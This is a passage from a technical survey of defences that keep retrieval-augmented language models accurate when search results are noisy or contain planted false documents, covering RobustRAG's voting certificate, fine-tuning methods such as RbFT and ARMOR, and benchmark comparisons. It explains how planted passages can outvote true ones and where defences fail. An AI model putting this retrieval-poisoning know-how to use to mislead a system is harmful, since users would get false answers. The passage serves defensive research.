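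In the example, documents 1 and 2 each produce the answer *The Dark Side of the Moon*, documents 4 and 5 each produce *Wish You Were Here*, and document 3 produces "I don't know". RobustRAG has no rule for breaking this tie, although the model's memory may help in the final call. If document 3 were a third true passage, the right album would win three to two.

The keyword filter's threshold has to suit the number of documents. The filter keeps a keyword that appears in at least min(αn, β) of the n answers that aren't refusals. In the paper's short-answer tests, α is 0.2 and β is 3, so with ten answers a keyword has to appear in two. With the four answers in the example, the threshold is 0.8, so every keyword passes. With five answers and α raised to 0.6, the threshold would be three, and only an album named in a majority of them would survive.

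### What RobustRAG's certificate proves

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that planting a given number of documents would not change the outcome, whatever they contain. The proof is easiest to follow when the outcome is decided by a vote.

Let k be the number of documents and k′ the number that an attacker can plant. The planted documents push out the k′ lowest-ranked originals, so the other k − k′ originals remain. Count the votes from these. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leader is certain to win when:

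v₁ − v₂ > k′

This holds because each document is read separately and contributes at most one vote, so k′ planted documents can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

With k = 5 and k′ = 2, three original documents remain. If all three name *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the lead is 3 and the answer is safe. If one of them is the general overview, the lead is 2, and two planted documents can force a tie, as they do in the example.

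Under the same formula, a certificate is possible only if k′ is less than k/2. The leader can't have more votes than there are remaining originals, so v₁ is at most k − k′, and the condition therefore requires k − k′ > k′. With ten documents, no question can have a certificate against five planted ones. Once the false documents outnumber the useful ones, the vote will tend to favour the false answer. Documents that produce "I don't know" don't vote, so even a minority of false documents can win if most of the others are noisy. This may be common, because about 70% of the Google passages that Wang and colleagues collected did not directly contain the answer.

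The keyword version needs a longer calculation. Some keywords appear in so many of the clean answers that they will always pass the filter, since planted documents can't lower their count. Others are so rare that k′ extra mentions would not get them through. The attacker controls only whether the keywords in between pass. Xiang and colleagues run the final prompt with every combination of these and certify the question only if every resulting answer is correct. If there are too many to try, for example more than 15, they count the question as not certified.

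The paper's main result covers one planted document among ten, with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B:

| Type of question | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 78% to 81% | 69% to 71% |
| Short answer | 53% to 71% | 26% to 38% |

Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose answer is correct and provably stays correct. Each dataset had 100 questions, so these figures are uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. The calculation counts every doubtful case as a failure, so a question without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable.

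The certificate is a research measurement. Calculating it requires the correct answer and documents known to be clean. A search engine operator has neither for a live question, so the operator could not attach a certificate to each answer. The certificate also covers only added documents. It offers no protection when most of the original search results are wrong, because there is then no correct majority to preserve.

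Another drawback of keeping the documents apart is that some questions can only be answered by combining facts from more than one. In one Chain-of-Note example, the question is which language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. One document names the winner and another gives the language, so a model that reads each document alone may answer "I don't know" twice. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't need facts to be combined in this way, and they suggest splitting complex questions into simple ones.

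Putting several documents in each group would help, but one bad document can then spoil the whole group's answer, and there are fewer groups to outvote it. In one test, groups of three removed a 7-point loss of ordinary accuracy but weakened the certificate. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against deliberate attacks, also gets one answer per document, but uses the answers only to select a consistent set of documents, which the generator then reads together.

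### Skipping the search

Two methods limit a model's exposure to misleading documents by retrieving only when the model seems to need help. SKR (self-knowledge guided retrieval) decides whether to retrieve before the model starts answering. One version looks up similar earlier questions and checks whether the model could answer them without retrieval. DRAGIN makes the decision while the model is writing its answer. It searches when the model becomes uncertain about an important word, and the model then continues writing with the new documents.

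A model with enough stored knowledge of Pink Floyd would answer the example question without retrieving the false documents. SKR would need one model call for the answer and sometimes another to decide whether to retrieve. The number of calls in DRAGIN varies, because each point of high uncertainty during generation can trigger another search and another call.

Both methods work only if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether its answer is correct. If the model is confident about the wrong album, it will skip the search that could have corrected it. If its confidence is low, it will search, receive the five documents and have no defence against documents 4 and 5. Skipping the search therefore protects only the questions for which the model hardly needed documents.

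Results in the AstuteRAG paper give a rough estimate of how well models make this kind of choice. The paper tests Self-Route, the simpler method that switches between answering with and without documents. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Self-Route scored 58.1%, 2.6 points above plain RAG. A switch that always picked the right answer when only one of the two was right would have scored 64.6%, 9.1 points above plain RAG, so Self-Route achieved less than a third of the possible gain. Newer models may choose better, but in tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 became less accurate when it could decide whether to search.

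### What the methods cost

Tu and colleagues timed several of these methods on the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with five documents per question. The numbers of calls are for the default procedures, with RobustRAG in its keyword version:

| Method | Calls to the generator | Seconds per question | Compared with plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 1 | 0.193 | 1.0 times |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 0.198 | 1.0 times |
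| Corrective RAG | 1, plus the evaluator | 0.401 | 2.1 times |
| RobustRAG | 6 | 1.207 | 6.3 times |
| AstuteRAG | 2 | 3.417 | 17.7 times |

A defence that makes fewer model calls isn't necessarily faster. AstuteRAG makes a third as many calls as RobustRAG but takes almost three times as long. A model processes its input quickly but generates output one token at a time, and AstuteRAG needs it to generate a document, a summary of each group and a set of confidence scores. RobustRAG's separate answers are short, and each call processes only one document.

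This probably also explains why Wang and colleagues put AstuteRAG's overhead at less than 5%. They counted tokens and calls instead of seconds. Most of the tokens in their test are in the ten retrieved passages, which plain RAG also reads, so a few hundred written tokens add little to the count but a lot to the waiting time. AstuteRAG may be fairly cheap for someone who pays by the token, although providers often charge more for written tokens than for read ones.

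In Tu and colleagues' test, InstructRAG took surprisingly little time for a method that writes explanations. Chain-of-Note, which also writes before it answers, took about 20 times as long as direct answering in its own paper. Perhaps InstructRAG's explanations in the test were very short, which would also have given the method less chance to work.

RobustRAG appears faster in its own paper, taking 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG. Those tests used a larger model and ten documents, and the range includes the faster version of RobustRAG, which adds up word probabilities. The time reported for Corrective RAG excludes the web search, so the complete method would be slower whenever the evaluator rejects the documents.

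## How does fine-tuning teach a model to cope with bad documents?

Researchers fine-tune the generator by putting bad documents in the training prompts and training the model to give the right answer anyway. This happens once, before anyone uses the model, so it doesn't slow down answers. In the timing test by Tu and colleagues, their fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B took 0.196 seconds per question, about the same as plain RAG.

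Most of these methods build on the standard training loss. For a question q, documents D and a correct answer a of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(aₜ | q, D, the tokens before aₜ)

The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, but it doesn't show how the model reaches that answer. Suppose training teaches a model to answer that "Time" is on *The Dark Side of the Moon* even when a passage places it on *Wish You Were Here*. The model may have learned to judge documents, or to fall back on memory when a passage looks doubtful. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the false passages in the training set. Relying on that style would work on a test with passages from the same source, but not on false passages that someone else wrote.

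### The early recipes: RetRobust and RAAT

In 2023, Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on a simple mixture they called RetRobust. Each training question came with the retriever's top passage, a low-ranked passage or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. For single-step questions, 1,000 examples were enough, and training took no more than a few hours.

They also dropped single-step questions that a much larger model, a version of GPT-3, could not answer. If the passage lacks the answer and the model can't answer without it, training on the correct answer rewards guessing. The filter is only a partial solution, because Llama-2-13B presumably can't answer some of the questions that GPT-3 can.

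With random passages, the trained model did about as well as a version trained and tested without documents. With low-ranked passages, it beat that version by 3.8 points on Natural Questions and 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so it had not simply learned to ignore documents.

The training mixture mattered mainly for random passages, on which a model trained only on top passages was 3.2 points worse than RetRobust. On top search results, the gap was only 0.2 points. RetRobust's training included no deliberately false passages.

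Fang, Bai and colleagues added false passages a year later in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of each question. One has only a gold document, and the others add an irrelevant, a noisy or a counterfactual document to it. At each step, the method computes the loss on all four versions and combines the largest and the smallest:

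L = L_max + w × (L_max − L_min)²

The first term trains the model on whichever version it currently handles worst. The second penalises the gap in loss between the worst and best versions, with w set to 0.1. If the losses are 0.4 with the gold document alone, 0.5 with an irrelevant document added, 0.9 with a noisy one and 1.4 with a counterfactual one, then L is 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.5. In this example, a small decrease in the counterfactual loss lowers L six times as much as an equal increase in the gold-only loss, which would also narrow the gap.

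RAAT also adds a small classifier that predicts which of the four versions the model was given. The total loss is 2L + L_class, where L_class is the classifier's loss.

Fang and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions. These are the average EM scores, in percent:

| Training documents | Gold only | Gold + irrelevant | Gold + noisy | Gold + counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
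| Gold only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| RetRobust's mixture | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four versions, ordinary loss | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Most of the robustness came from training on all four versions, which reduced the damage done by a counterfactual document from 8.6 points to 0.9. RAAT's special loss did not reduce it further. Its advantage over the ordinary loss is about as large with no bad documents, so it looks more like a general improvement in reading. Part of the gain from training on all four versions may also be a general improvement, since that model saw each question four times as often.

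RAAT's gap penalty and classifier added little on average. Removing the penalty lowered average EM by 0.7 points, and removing the classifier lowered it by 0.5. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The penalty mattered more for irrelevant documents, where removing it lowered EM by 2.9 points. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) argues that such complex methods help less as models get stronger.

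Fang and colleagues also examined the trained model's internal state after the last token of the prompt. Prompts with a counterfactual document formed a cluster far from the other three versions, which lay close together. The researchers take this as evidence that the model recognises noise, but the separation is clear only for counterfactual documents. These are gold passages with one name swapped, and they appear next to a gold document that contradicts them. The model could be detecting the contradiction, or the traces that swapping a name leaves in a passage.

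### RbFT: label the defects, then answer anyway

Tu and colleagues train the model on two tasks at once. In the labelling task, which they call "defects detection", the model reads a question and five documents and labels each document as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. In the answering task, "utility extraction", the model reads a similarly damaged set of documents and must output only the correct answer.

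They sampled 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and used 18,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The training data covered noisy, irrelevant, counterfactual and mixed defects, with the replacement probability τ set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. The tests used the same kinds of defect and the same values of τ, plus the undamaged search results (τ = 0).

The two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, were trained for two passes through the data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

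W′ = W + (64/16) × B × A

The 16 is the rank, the shared inner dimension of B and A. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, training would adjust 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. This takes fewer computing resources and helps preserve the model's other abilities.

RbFT beat the prompting and filtering defences in the same paper, but the ablation, in which Tu and colleagues trained on each task separately, says more about how it works. These are the EM scores for Llama, in percent:

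| Test documents | No training | Labelling + clean questions | Answering task only | Both tasks (RbFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| All noisy | 16.9 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| All irrelevant | 7.1 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| All counterfactual | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |

The labelling model also trained on ordinary questions with undamaged search results, because otherwise it would have forgotten how to answer. It did best on clean retrieval, scoring 1.3 points above the full method. But when every document was counterfactual, it scored 22.7%, compared with 33.8% for the full method. Although it had practised labelling false documents, they misled it more than noisy ones did, so learning to label a false document apparently doesn't teach a model to disregard it when answering.

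By contrast, training only on the answering task helped a lot when every document was bad but slightly lowered the score on clean retrieval. Combining the tasks gave most of the benefit of each.

The ablation lacks a model trained only on the clean questions, without any labelling. Ordinary practice at answering questions might therefore explain the gain from 43.8% to 49.7%, and could explain much of the jump from 7.1% to 24.3% on irrelevant documents. Real search results often lack the answer, so even "clean" training sometimes requires the model to answer from memory. The untrained model already had some knowledge to draw on, as it scored 26.5% closed-book.

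### What RbFT's labels teach

In RbFT's labelling task, Tu and colleagues count every original search result as helpful, whether or not it contains the answer. In *ARMOR*, Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of the top three results the same retriever returned for HotpotQA questions directly supported the answer. Many of RbFT's "helpful" labels are therefore probably wrong, at least for multi-step questions. The noisy documents come from below rank 50, so the model may be learning to imitate the retriever's ranking.

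The false passages have a more recognisable source. Llama-3.2-3B writes all of them, in both the training and test sets, from the same prompt for a fluent and concise passage. The original Wikipedia chunks are 100 words long and often start or stop in the middle of a sentence, so a tidy passage may be a clue that its content is false.

Consistent with this explanation, Llama did worse with all-counterfactual documents than with all-noisy ones before training, but better after RbFT (33.8% against 31.1%). Qwen shows the same reversal. This could also be because false passages are rewrites of top search results, so they may contain more useful context than noisy passages, which come from below rank 50. The rewriting model may also have left parts of the correct answer in place. Testing on false passages written by a different writer would help separate these explanations.

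The paper's examples suggest that memory also plays a part. In one, the question is which Canadian city was home to the group that took over the tableware firm Roden Brothers in 1953. The "counterfactual" passages name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, and mention that Roden Brothers began in Toronto, but don't give the buyer's headquarters. The untrained model answered "Toronto", while the trained model correctly answered "Montreal", which it must have remembered or guessed.

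In another example, the trained model answered with the Shakespeare character Tybalt, who appears in neither of the noisy passages shown. Tu and colleagues found that the model spread its attention more evenly over the documents in these cases, which may help it use information stored in its parameters.

RbFT probably also teaches the model to guess when it should decline to answer. Its training target is always the correct answer, never a refusal, and it has no filter like RetRobust's for questions the model is unlikely to know the answer to.

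### ARMOR: three skills and a scheduler

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This doesn't require a reference answer for every step. *ARMOR* uses it for multi-step questions.

Wang and colleagues begin with a supervised warm-up on about 5,000 questions, which teaches the model to split a question into sub-questions, decide whether to search for each one, label every document it receives and write a sub-answer. They then use reinforcement learning on about 8,600 more questions to improve three skills, each with its own reward.

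**Knowing when to search.** The researchers check whether the model can answer the sub-question without documents, then score its decision:

| | Searches | Doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without documents | +1 | −1 |
| Right without documents | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the model's memory is right with probability p, the average reward is 1 − 1.5p for searching and 1.5p − 1 for not searching. The model should therefore skip the search only when p is greater than two-thirds.

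**Judging documents.** The model labels each document as gold, noisy or irrelevant. The reward depends on the margin m, the probability it gives to the correct label minus the highest probability it gives to a wrong one:

reward = tanh(6m)

If the model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct label and 30% to the next most likely label, the reward is 0.83. If it assigns 40% to the correct label and 50% to a wrong one, the reward is −0.54. A plain right-or-wrong reward would not distinguish a near miss from a confident error, and Wang and colleagues report that such a reward often makes training unstable. The task has no label for counterfactual documents, so it teaches the model to judge whether a document is relevant, but not whether it is true.

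**Answering.** A judge model scores each answer, and the method rescales the score to between −1 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 5, a score of 3 would become 0.2.

Training on all three rewards at once can pull the model in different directions, so a scheduler picks one skill for each of the 857 training rounds. Each skill s has a weight w(s), and its chance of selection is:

p(s) = (1 − γ) × w(s) / (sum of the weights) + γ/3

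With the paper's formula, γ comes to about 0.17, so every skill always has at least a 5.5% chance. After each round, the scheduler measures progress as the absolute difference between the new reward and the best earlier reward for that skill. It then updates the weight:

new w(s) = w(s) × exp(γ × progress / (3 × p(s))) + a small share of the total weight

Dividing by p(s) compensates for some skills getting fewer turns. If all three skills start equal and the selected one changes by 0.3, its weight grows by about 5%. Because the update uses the absolute difference, a skill that has become worse also gains weight. That should bring the model back to skills it is forgetting, although a skill whose reward only fluctuates would also get extra practice.

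ARMOR also changes how attempts are compared. The usual method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

ARMOR makes only two attempts per question. If it compared them only with each other, they would get advantages of equal size and opposite sign, however small the difference between their rewards, and equal rewards would give no training signal. Ties would be common when the only choice is whether to search. ARMOR therefore computes the average and standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch of ten questions. The drawback is that two attempts at an easy question can both get positive advantages, even if one is clearly worse.

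Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method from Qwen-3-1.7B's training and measured average correctness, in percent:

| Training | Correctness |
|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 52.2 |
| Full method | 63.9 |
| Skills chosen at random | 48.1 |
| Skills in a fixed order | 33.5 |
| Comparison within each question | 54.5 |
| Reward for answers only | 41.1 |
| Reward for answers only, comparison within each question | 52.1 |

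Only two versions beat the warm-up, so reinforcement learning can easily make the model worse. Wang and colleagues think the fixed order failed because of forgetting. The 16-point gap between the scheduler and random choice is harder to explain, because random choice also gives every skill regular practice. The batch-wide comparison helps only when combined with the scheduler. When the model is rewarded for answers alone, the comparison lowers correctness by 11 points.

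To limit stylistic clues, the researchers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to write the artificial parts of their data, so that no single model's style would dominate. But these parts include paraphrases of the gold documents, which the researchers use to control the noise ratio. In such a test, machine-written text could be a sign that a document is reliable, whereas in RbFT it could be a sign that a document is false.

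### OpenDecoder: using the retriever's scores

In plain RAG, the generator never learns how highly the retriever rated each document. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, feed that information into the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. They divide each document's score by the highest score in the set and give the instruction and the question a score of 1. With S for these scores, the modified formula is:

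attention = softmax(S × QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and d is the size of the key vectors. Suppose three documents have scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the model would otherwise give each a raw attention value of 4. Multiplying these values by the scores gives 4, 3 and 1, so the shares of attention change from a third each to about 71%, 26% and 4%.

However, a low score doesn't always reduce attention. Multiplying a negative raw value by a small number raises it towards zero. The model has to learn to use the scores, so Mo and colleagues fine-tune it. The full method combines the retriever's score with one from a language model that ranks documents and one from a model that predicts how well the search will work. The training prompts contain five top search results, three lower-ranked documents and two irrelevant ones, in shuffled order.

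Mo and colleagues expect the model to rely on memory when all the documents have low scores, but dividing each score by the highest one hides whether the scores are low. If every document has the same poor score, each one ends up with a 1, as it would if they were all excellent.

The results also suggest that the scores do more than pick out good documents. With ordinary retrieval, adding them to standard fine-tuning raised average F1 over five datasets from 29.7 to 32.7. F1 rose almost as much with only random documents, from 22.8 to 25.7, although there was nothing useful to pick out. Because the scores measure relevance, they should not protect against a false passage that matches the question well, but the paper doesn't test such passages.

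### RAGShaper: practice for search agents

Fine-tuning a search agent requires examples of whole searches. *RAGShaper* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates these automatically. One agent explores Wikipedia from a starting topic, collects linked facts and writes misleading documents about them. A language model then turns the facts into a question, and a "teacher" agent, gpt-oss-120b, tries to answer it by searching.

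The misleading documents, or distractors, come in four types:

- a near-copy with the wrong date or version, such as the 2025 financial report when the question is about 2024
- a false shortcut that links two facts directly and skips the step between them
- a fragment that contains only part of the answer
- an opinion that contradicts the facts

The teacher model's first search always returns two distractors among the results. Each later search has a 50% chance of including two, unless the previous search returned some, in which case it includes none. Tao and colleagues keep only the runs that end in a correct answer, then train a smaller model to imitate the teacher's reasoning and queries.

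They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,500 such examples and tested it on four question sets. Average EM was 48.8% when the training data included distractors and 33.8% when it did not. The gap is this large partly because the distractor-free data were poor. Training on the same number of human-written questions, with no planted distractors, gave 42.3%, so the advantage over ordinary training data is 6.5 points. Removing the distractors may also have made the practice questions easier, because the method selects facts partly by how many documents surround them.

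Still, this is some of the better evidence that training on planted documents teaches more than the style of planted text. The test sets require ordinary searches of Wikipedia, where recognising machine-written distractors would help little. Memory is also an unlikely explanation, because the student learned mostly from examples of checking documents. The teacher never answered directly from memory in its searches, and in only 4.2% of them did it answer correctly after failing to find useful information.

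### Training a model to trust its documents

Some researchers train for the opposite habit. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward answers that depend on the evidence. This is largely the team that built the PRGB benchmark, where placeholders prevent a model from answering from memory. They compare the probability of a response y with all documents D and with the most important supporting document d removed:

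contribution = log P(y | q, D) − log P(y | q, D without d)

If the document makes the response four times as likely, the contribution is 1.39. If the model would have given the same response anyway, the contribution and the reward are both close to 0. The method divides the contribution by the square root of the response's length, because otherwise the model learns to write long, repetitive answers. One version also sets the reward to 0 if the answer is wrong.

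During training, the model's responses became increasingly unlikely when the supporting document was removed. Its accuracy without documents hardly changed, so it had kept its knowledge but learned to rely on it less. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a false document, whereas RbFT rewards such an answer. *CTRL-RAG* might suit a company that searches its own checked records, while RbFT is better suited to a system that searches documents anyone can write.

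## Which family of defence does best on the same test?

Fine-tuned models get the highest average scores in every comparison here that includes them. They also start with an advantage, because their training included questions, and often bad documents, like those in the test. Prompting and filtering defences get no such training, and whether they improve on plain RAG at all depends on how bad the documents are, which model uses them and how the answers are scored.

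### RbFT against prompting and filtering

Tu and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method, RbFT, with two prompting defences and two filtering ones. They used 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with five documents per question and Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. The replacement documents were a random mixture of noisy, irrelevant and counterfactual ones. These are the average EM scores, in percent:

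| Method | Family | Original search results | τ = 0.4 | Every document defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Plain RAG | None | 43.8 | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| InstructRAG | Prompting | 38.0 | 31.4 | 11.2 |
| AstuteRAG | Prompting | 37.6 | 33.2 | 21.1 |
| RobustRAG | Filtering | 32.1 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| Corrective RAG | Filtering | 39.4 | 32.9 | 17.3 |
| RbFT | Fine-tuning | 48.4 | 44.4 | 31.9 |

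Only RbFT beat plain RAG on the original search results. The other four defences lowered the score by 4 to 12 points, and they were still behind plain RAG at τ = 0.4. When every document was defective, AstuteRAG nearly doubled plain RAG's score, but only RbFT beat the model's score with no documents. The results for Qwen2.5-3B have the same pattern.

The untrained defences work better against some kinds of defect than others. With only irrelevant documents, Corrective RAG scored 21.9% and AstuteRAG 22.1%, compared with 7.1% for plain RAG, so both were fairly good at ignoring useless text. RobustRAG scored just 4.0%, probably because it has the model read each document separately and has no answers to combine when the model finds none. With only counterfactual documents, Corrective RAG fell to 13.5%, as one would expect from a filter that grades relevance.

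Some choices in this test favour RbFT. Corrective RAG ran without its web search, the step designed for when retrieval fails completely, so the 17.3% is weak evidence about the full method.

Scoring by EM also favours a model that has learned the expected form of the answer. RbFT was trained on reference answers from the same three datasets, while the untrained defences had only their instructions to indicate that form. This can greatly affect the scores of methods that write at length, such as Chain-of-Note. In Tu and colleagues' test, RbFT leads AstuteRAG by about 11 points on the original search results under both EM and F1. But F1 also penalises extra words, and they didn't use a judge model.

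Tu and colleagues may also have tested the weaker version of InstructRAG. They group it with methods that change how a model answers, which suggests they used the version with examples or instructions in the prompt. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026), a paper on neuron-guided training, uses the fine-tuned version as a baseline, and *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025), which introduces a defence called WinnowRAG, lists InstructRAG among the trained methods. The fine-tuned version would have been a better match for RbFT, because both would have been trained on the questions.

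### How much of the lead comes from ordinary training?

RbFT was trained on the same datasets, defect recipes and values of τ used in the test, so some of its lead may come from ordinary training on the questions. Tu and colleagues' ablation does not test this, because it includes no model fine-tuned only on ordinary search results.

The closest substitute is the version trained to answer from ordinary search results, with defective documents appearing only in the labelling task. At τ = 0.4 with mixed defects, it scored 43.7%, compared with 36.8% for plain RAG and 44.4% for RbFT, so it achieved 6.9 of RbFT's 7.6 points of improvement. When every document was defective, it achieved 14.3 of 20.5 points and scored 25.7%, slightly below closed-book. Training on answering from defective documents therefore seems to matter mainly when retrieval fails badly. The labelling task may have contributed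 to these gains, in which case ordinary training alone would achieve less.

Tu and colleagues point out that even the top search results usually include some defective documents, and suggest that RbFT leads on the original results because it has learned to handle these. The ablation supports this only in part, because training on bad documents without the labelling task slightly lowered the score on the original results.

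A later test by a different team includes the missing baseline. Mo and colleagues retrained RbFT and reran several other defences for comparison with their own method, OpenDecoder, which feeds retrieval scores into the model's attention. They used Qwen2.5-3B with ten documents per question. The fine-tuned models trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the test added TriviaQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and a set of factual questions called PopQA. In the mixed condition, five of the ten documents were top search results, three were lower-ranked and two were irrelevant. These are the average F1 scores:

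| Method | Original search results | Mixed | All irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no training | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Plain RAG | 17.4 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| AstuteRAG | 32.9 | 28.8 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.7 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| RbFT | 34.2 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| OpenDecoder | 34.9 | 34.2 | 27.7 |

RbFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.6 points on the original search results, 2.1 on the mixture and 2.8 on irrelevant documents. The gain on the original results supports Tu and colleagues' claim that training on retrieval defects helps even with ordinary retrieval. That gain averaged 6.1 points on the two datasets used for training and 3.5 on the other three.

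Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 12.2 of the 16.8 points between plain RAG and RbFT on the original results. But plain RAG's F1 is suspiciously low. It averages 22.9 on the three datasets that both teams used, whereas Tu and colleagues reported 50.7 with the same model and a retriever from the same family. Its EM is also higher than its F1, which is impossible under standard scoring. Most likely, plain RAG wrote long answers and the EM score accepted any answer that contained the reference. If so, part of the gain from training came from shorter answers.

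The gap between RbFT and ordinary fine-tuning is more trustworthy because both models learned to give short answers. It is smaller, at 3.1, 0.7 and 1.2 points of reported EM.

The same table suggests that an untrained model's closed-book score is too low a baseline. Given only irrelevant documents, the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 22.8, compared with 18.5 for the untrained model without documents. Irrelevant documents can't supply answers, so training must have improved either the model's recall or the form of its answers. Training would probably also raise the closed-book score of 26.5% in Tu and colleagues' test. RbFT's 28.2% on irrelevant documents roughly indicates what the trained model can do from memory, and its 31.9% on mixed defects is less than 4 points higher.

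AstuteRAG's ranking also depends on who ran the test. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, it scored lower than plain RAG on the original search results. Here, without any training, it beats ordinary fine-tuning on those search results and comes within 1.4 points of RbFT. Plain RAG's low F1 explains why AstuteRAG looks so much better by comparison, but not why it comes so close to RbFT.

RbFT may be weaker in this rerun than in its own paper. Its average F1 with ordinary retrieval on the three shared datasets is 41.1, compared with 56.8 for the same base model in the original test. Mo and colleagues trained RbFT with OpenDecoder's settings, including one pass through the data instead of two, and didn't train it on TriviaQA. The mixed condition also has the same composition as OpenDecoder's training prompts. OpenDecoder leads RbFT by 0.7 points on the original results and 2.0 on the mixture,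 which may simply be because this test favours OpenDecoder, as the earlier one favoured RbFT.

Some papers don't rerun the methods they compare against. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* takes its scores for RetRobust and for Self-RAG, a trained method, from the InstructRAG paper. This keeps the base model the same, which using scores from the methods' original papers would not, but the scores also depend on the settings that InstructRAG's developers chose for those two methods.

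### Why did RbFT do better with false documents than with irrelevant ones?

RbFT scored 33.8% when every document was counterfactual and 28.2% when every document was irrelevant. This is odd, because a passage that states a false answer should do more harm than an irrelevant one.

This result, like RbFT's better scores on false documents than on noisy ones, has two possible explanations. The false passages may contain useful context that irrelevant passages lack, or RbFT may have learned to recognise the style of the small model that wrote them. In the second case, RbFT could rule out the stated answer and would also have a hint about the type of answer the question needs.

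The other methods' results are mixed, so they don't settle the question. AstuteRAG and Corrective RAG did worse with false documents than with irrelevant ones, even though they had the same context available. But InstructRAG scored 9.6% on false documents and 4.0% on irrelevant ones, and RobustRAG's scores were similar. Neither had trained on the rewritten passages, so related context, or parts of the correct answer left after the rewriting, can apparently help a method that hasn't learned their style.

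The ablation also fits both readings. The model trained only on the answering task did better with false documents, 30.3% against 25.4%, while the one trained only to label defects did slightly worse, 22.7% against 24.3%. A more direct test would be to have the same small model rewrite true passages. If RbFT had learned that model's style, it would distrust the rewritten passages too.

### When is an untrained defence worth using?

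Zhang and colleagues left fine-tuned defences out of their Magic Mushroom benchmark, on the grounds that it would be unfair to include methods that need training data. The benchmark therefore can't rank fine-tuning against the others, but it does compare several untrained defences over the full range of noise. These are the correctness scores for Llama-3.1-8B on single-step questions, in percent:

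| Method | 0% noise | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 84.1 | 76.8 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Chain-of-Note | 87.1 | 80.2 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| Corrective RAG | 70.9 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 | 21.7 |
| DRAGIN | 57.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 30.9 |
| SKR | 41.5 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

Corrective RAG and the two methods that sometimes skip the search, DRAGIN and SKR, all score lower than plain RAG, even at 90% noise, until no gold documents are left. Chain-of-Note does the opposite, scoring higher than plain RAG at every noise ratio except 100%.

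SKR is the steadiest method in the table, but mostly because it stays close to the model's closed-book score of 36.8%. This may be because SKR usually chose not to search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SKR and DRAGIN assess the documents and may reject useful ones, but that can't explain SKR's result, because SKR decides whether to search before the model sees any documents.

Zhang and colleagues also report how many answers the documents corrected and how many they spoiled. At 30% noise, plain RAG gained 44.1 points of correctness on questions the model had got wrong without documents and lost 4.1 on questions it had got right. SKR gained only 8.5 points and lost 4.9, so it gave up most of the benefit without reducing the harm. SKR's caution helped at 100% noise, where SKR lost 5.9 points and plain RAG lost 24.2.

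A defence like this is worth using only if retrieval fails completely often enough. Suppose that a share p of the questions meet 100% noise and the rest meet 30%. The average scores are then:

plain RAG = 76.8 × (1 − p) + 18.0 × p

SKR = 40.3 × (1 − p) + 36.7 × p

SKR loses 36.5 points on each question with 30% noise and gains 18.7 on each question with 100% noise. The two methods break even when:

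p = 36.5 / (36.5 + 18.7) ≈ 66%

So about two-thirds of the questions would need to have no gold document at all before SKR became the better choice. The same calculation works for the other methods:

| Alternative to plain RAG | Points lost at 30% noise | Points gained at 100% noise | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKR | 36.5 | 18.7 | 66% |
| DRAGIN | 22.2 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Corrective RAG | 8.6 | 3.7 | 70% |
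| Never searching | 40.0 | 18.8 | 68% |

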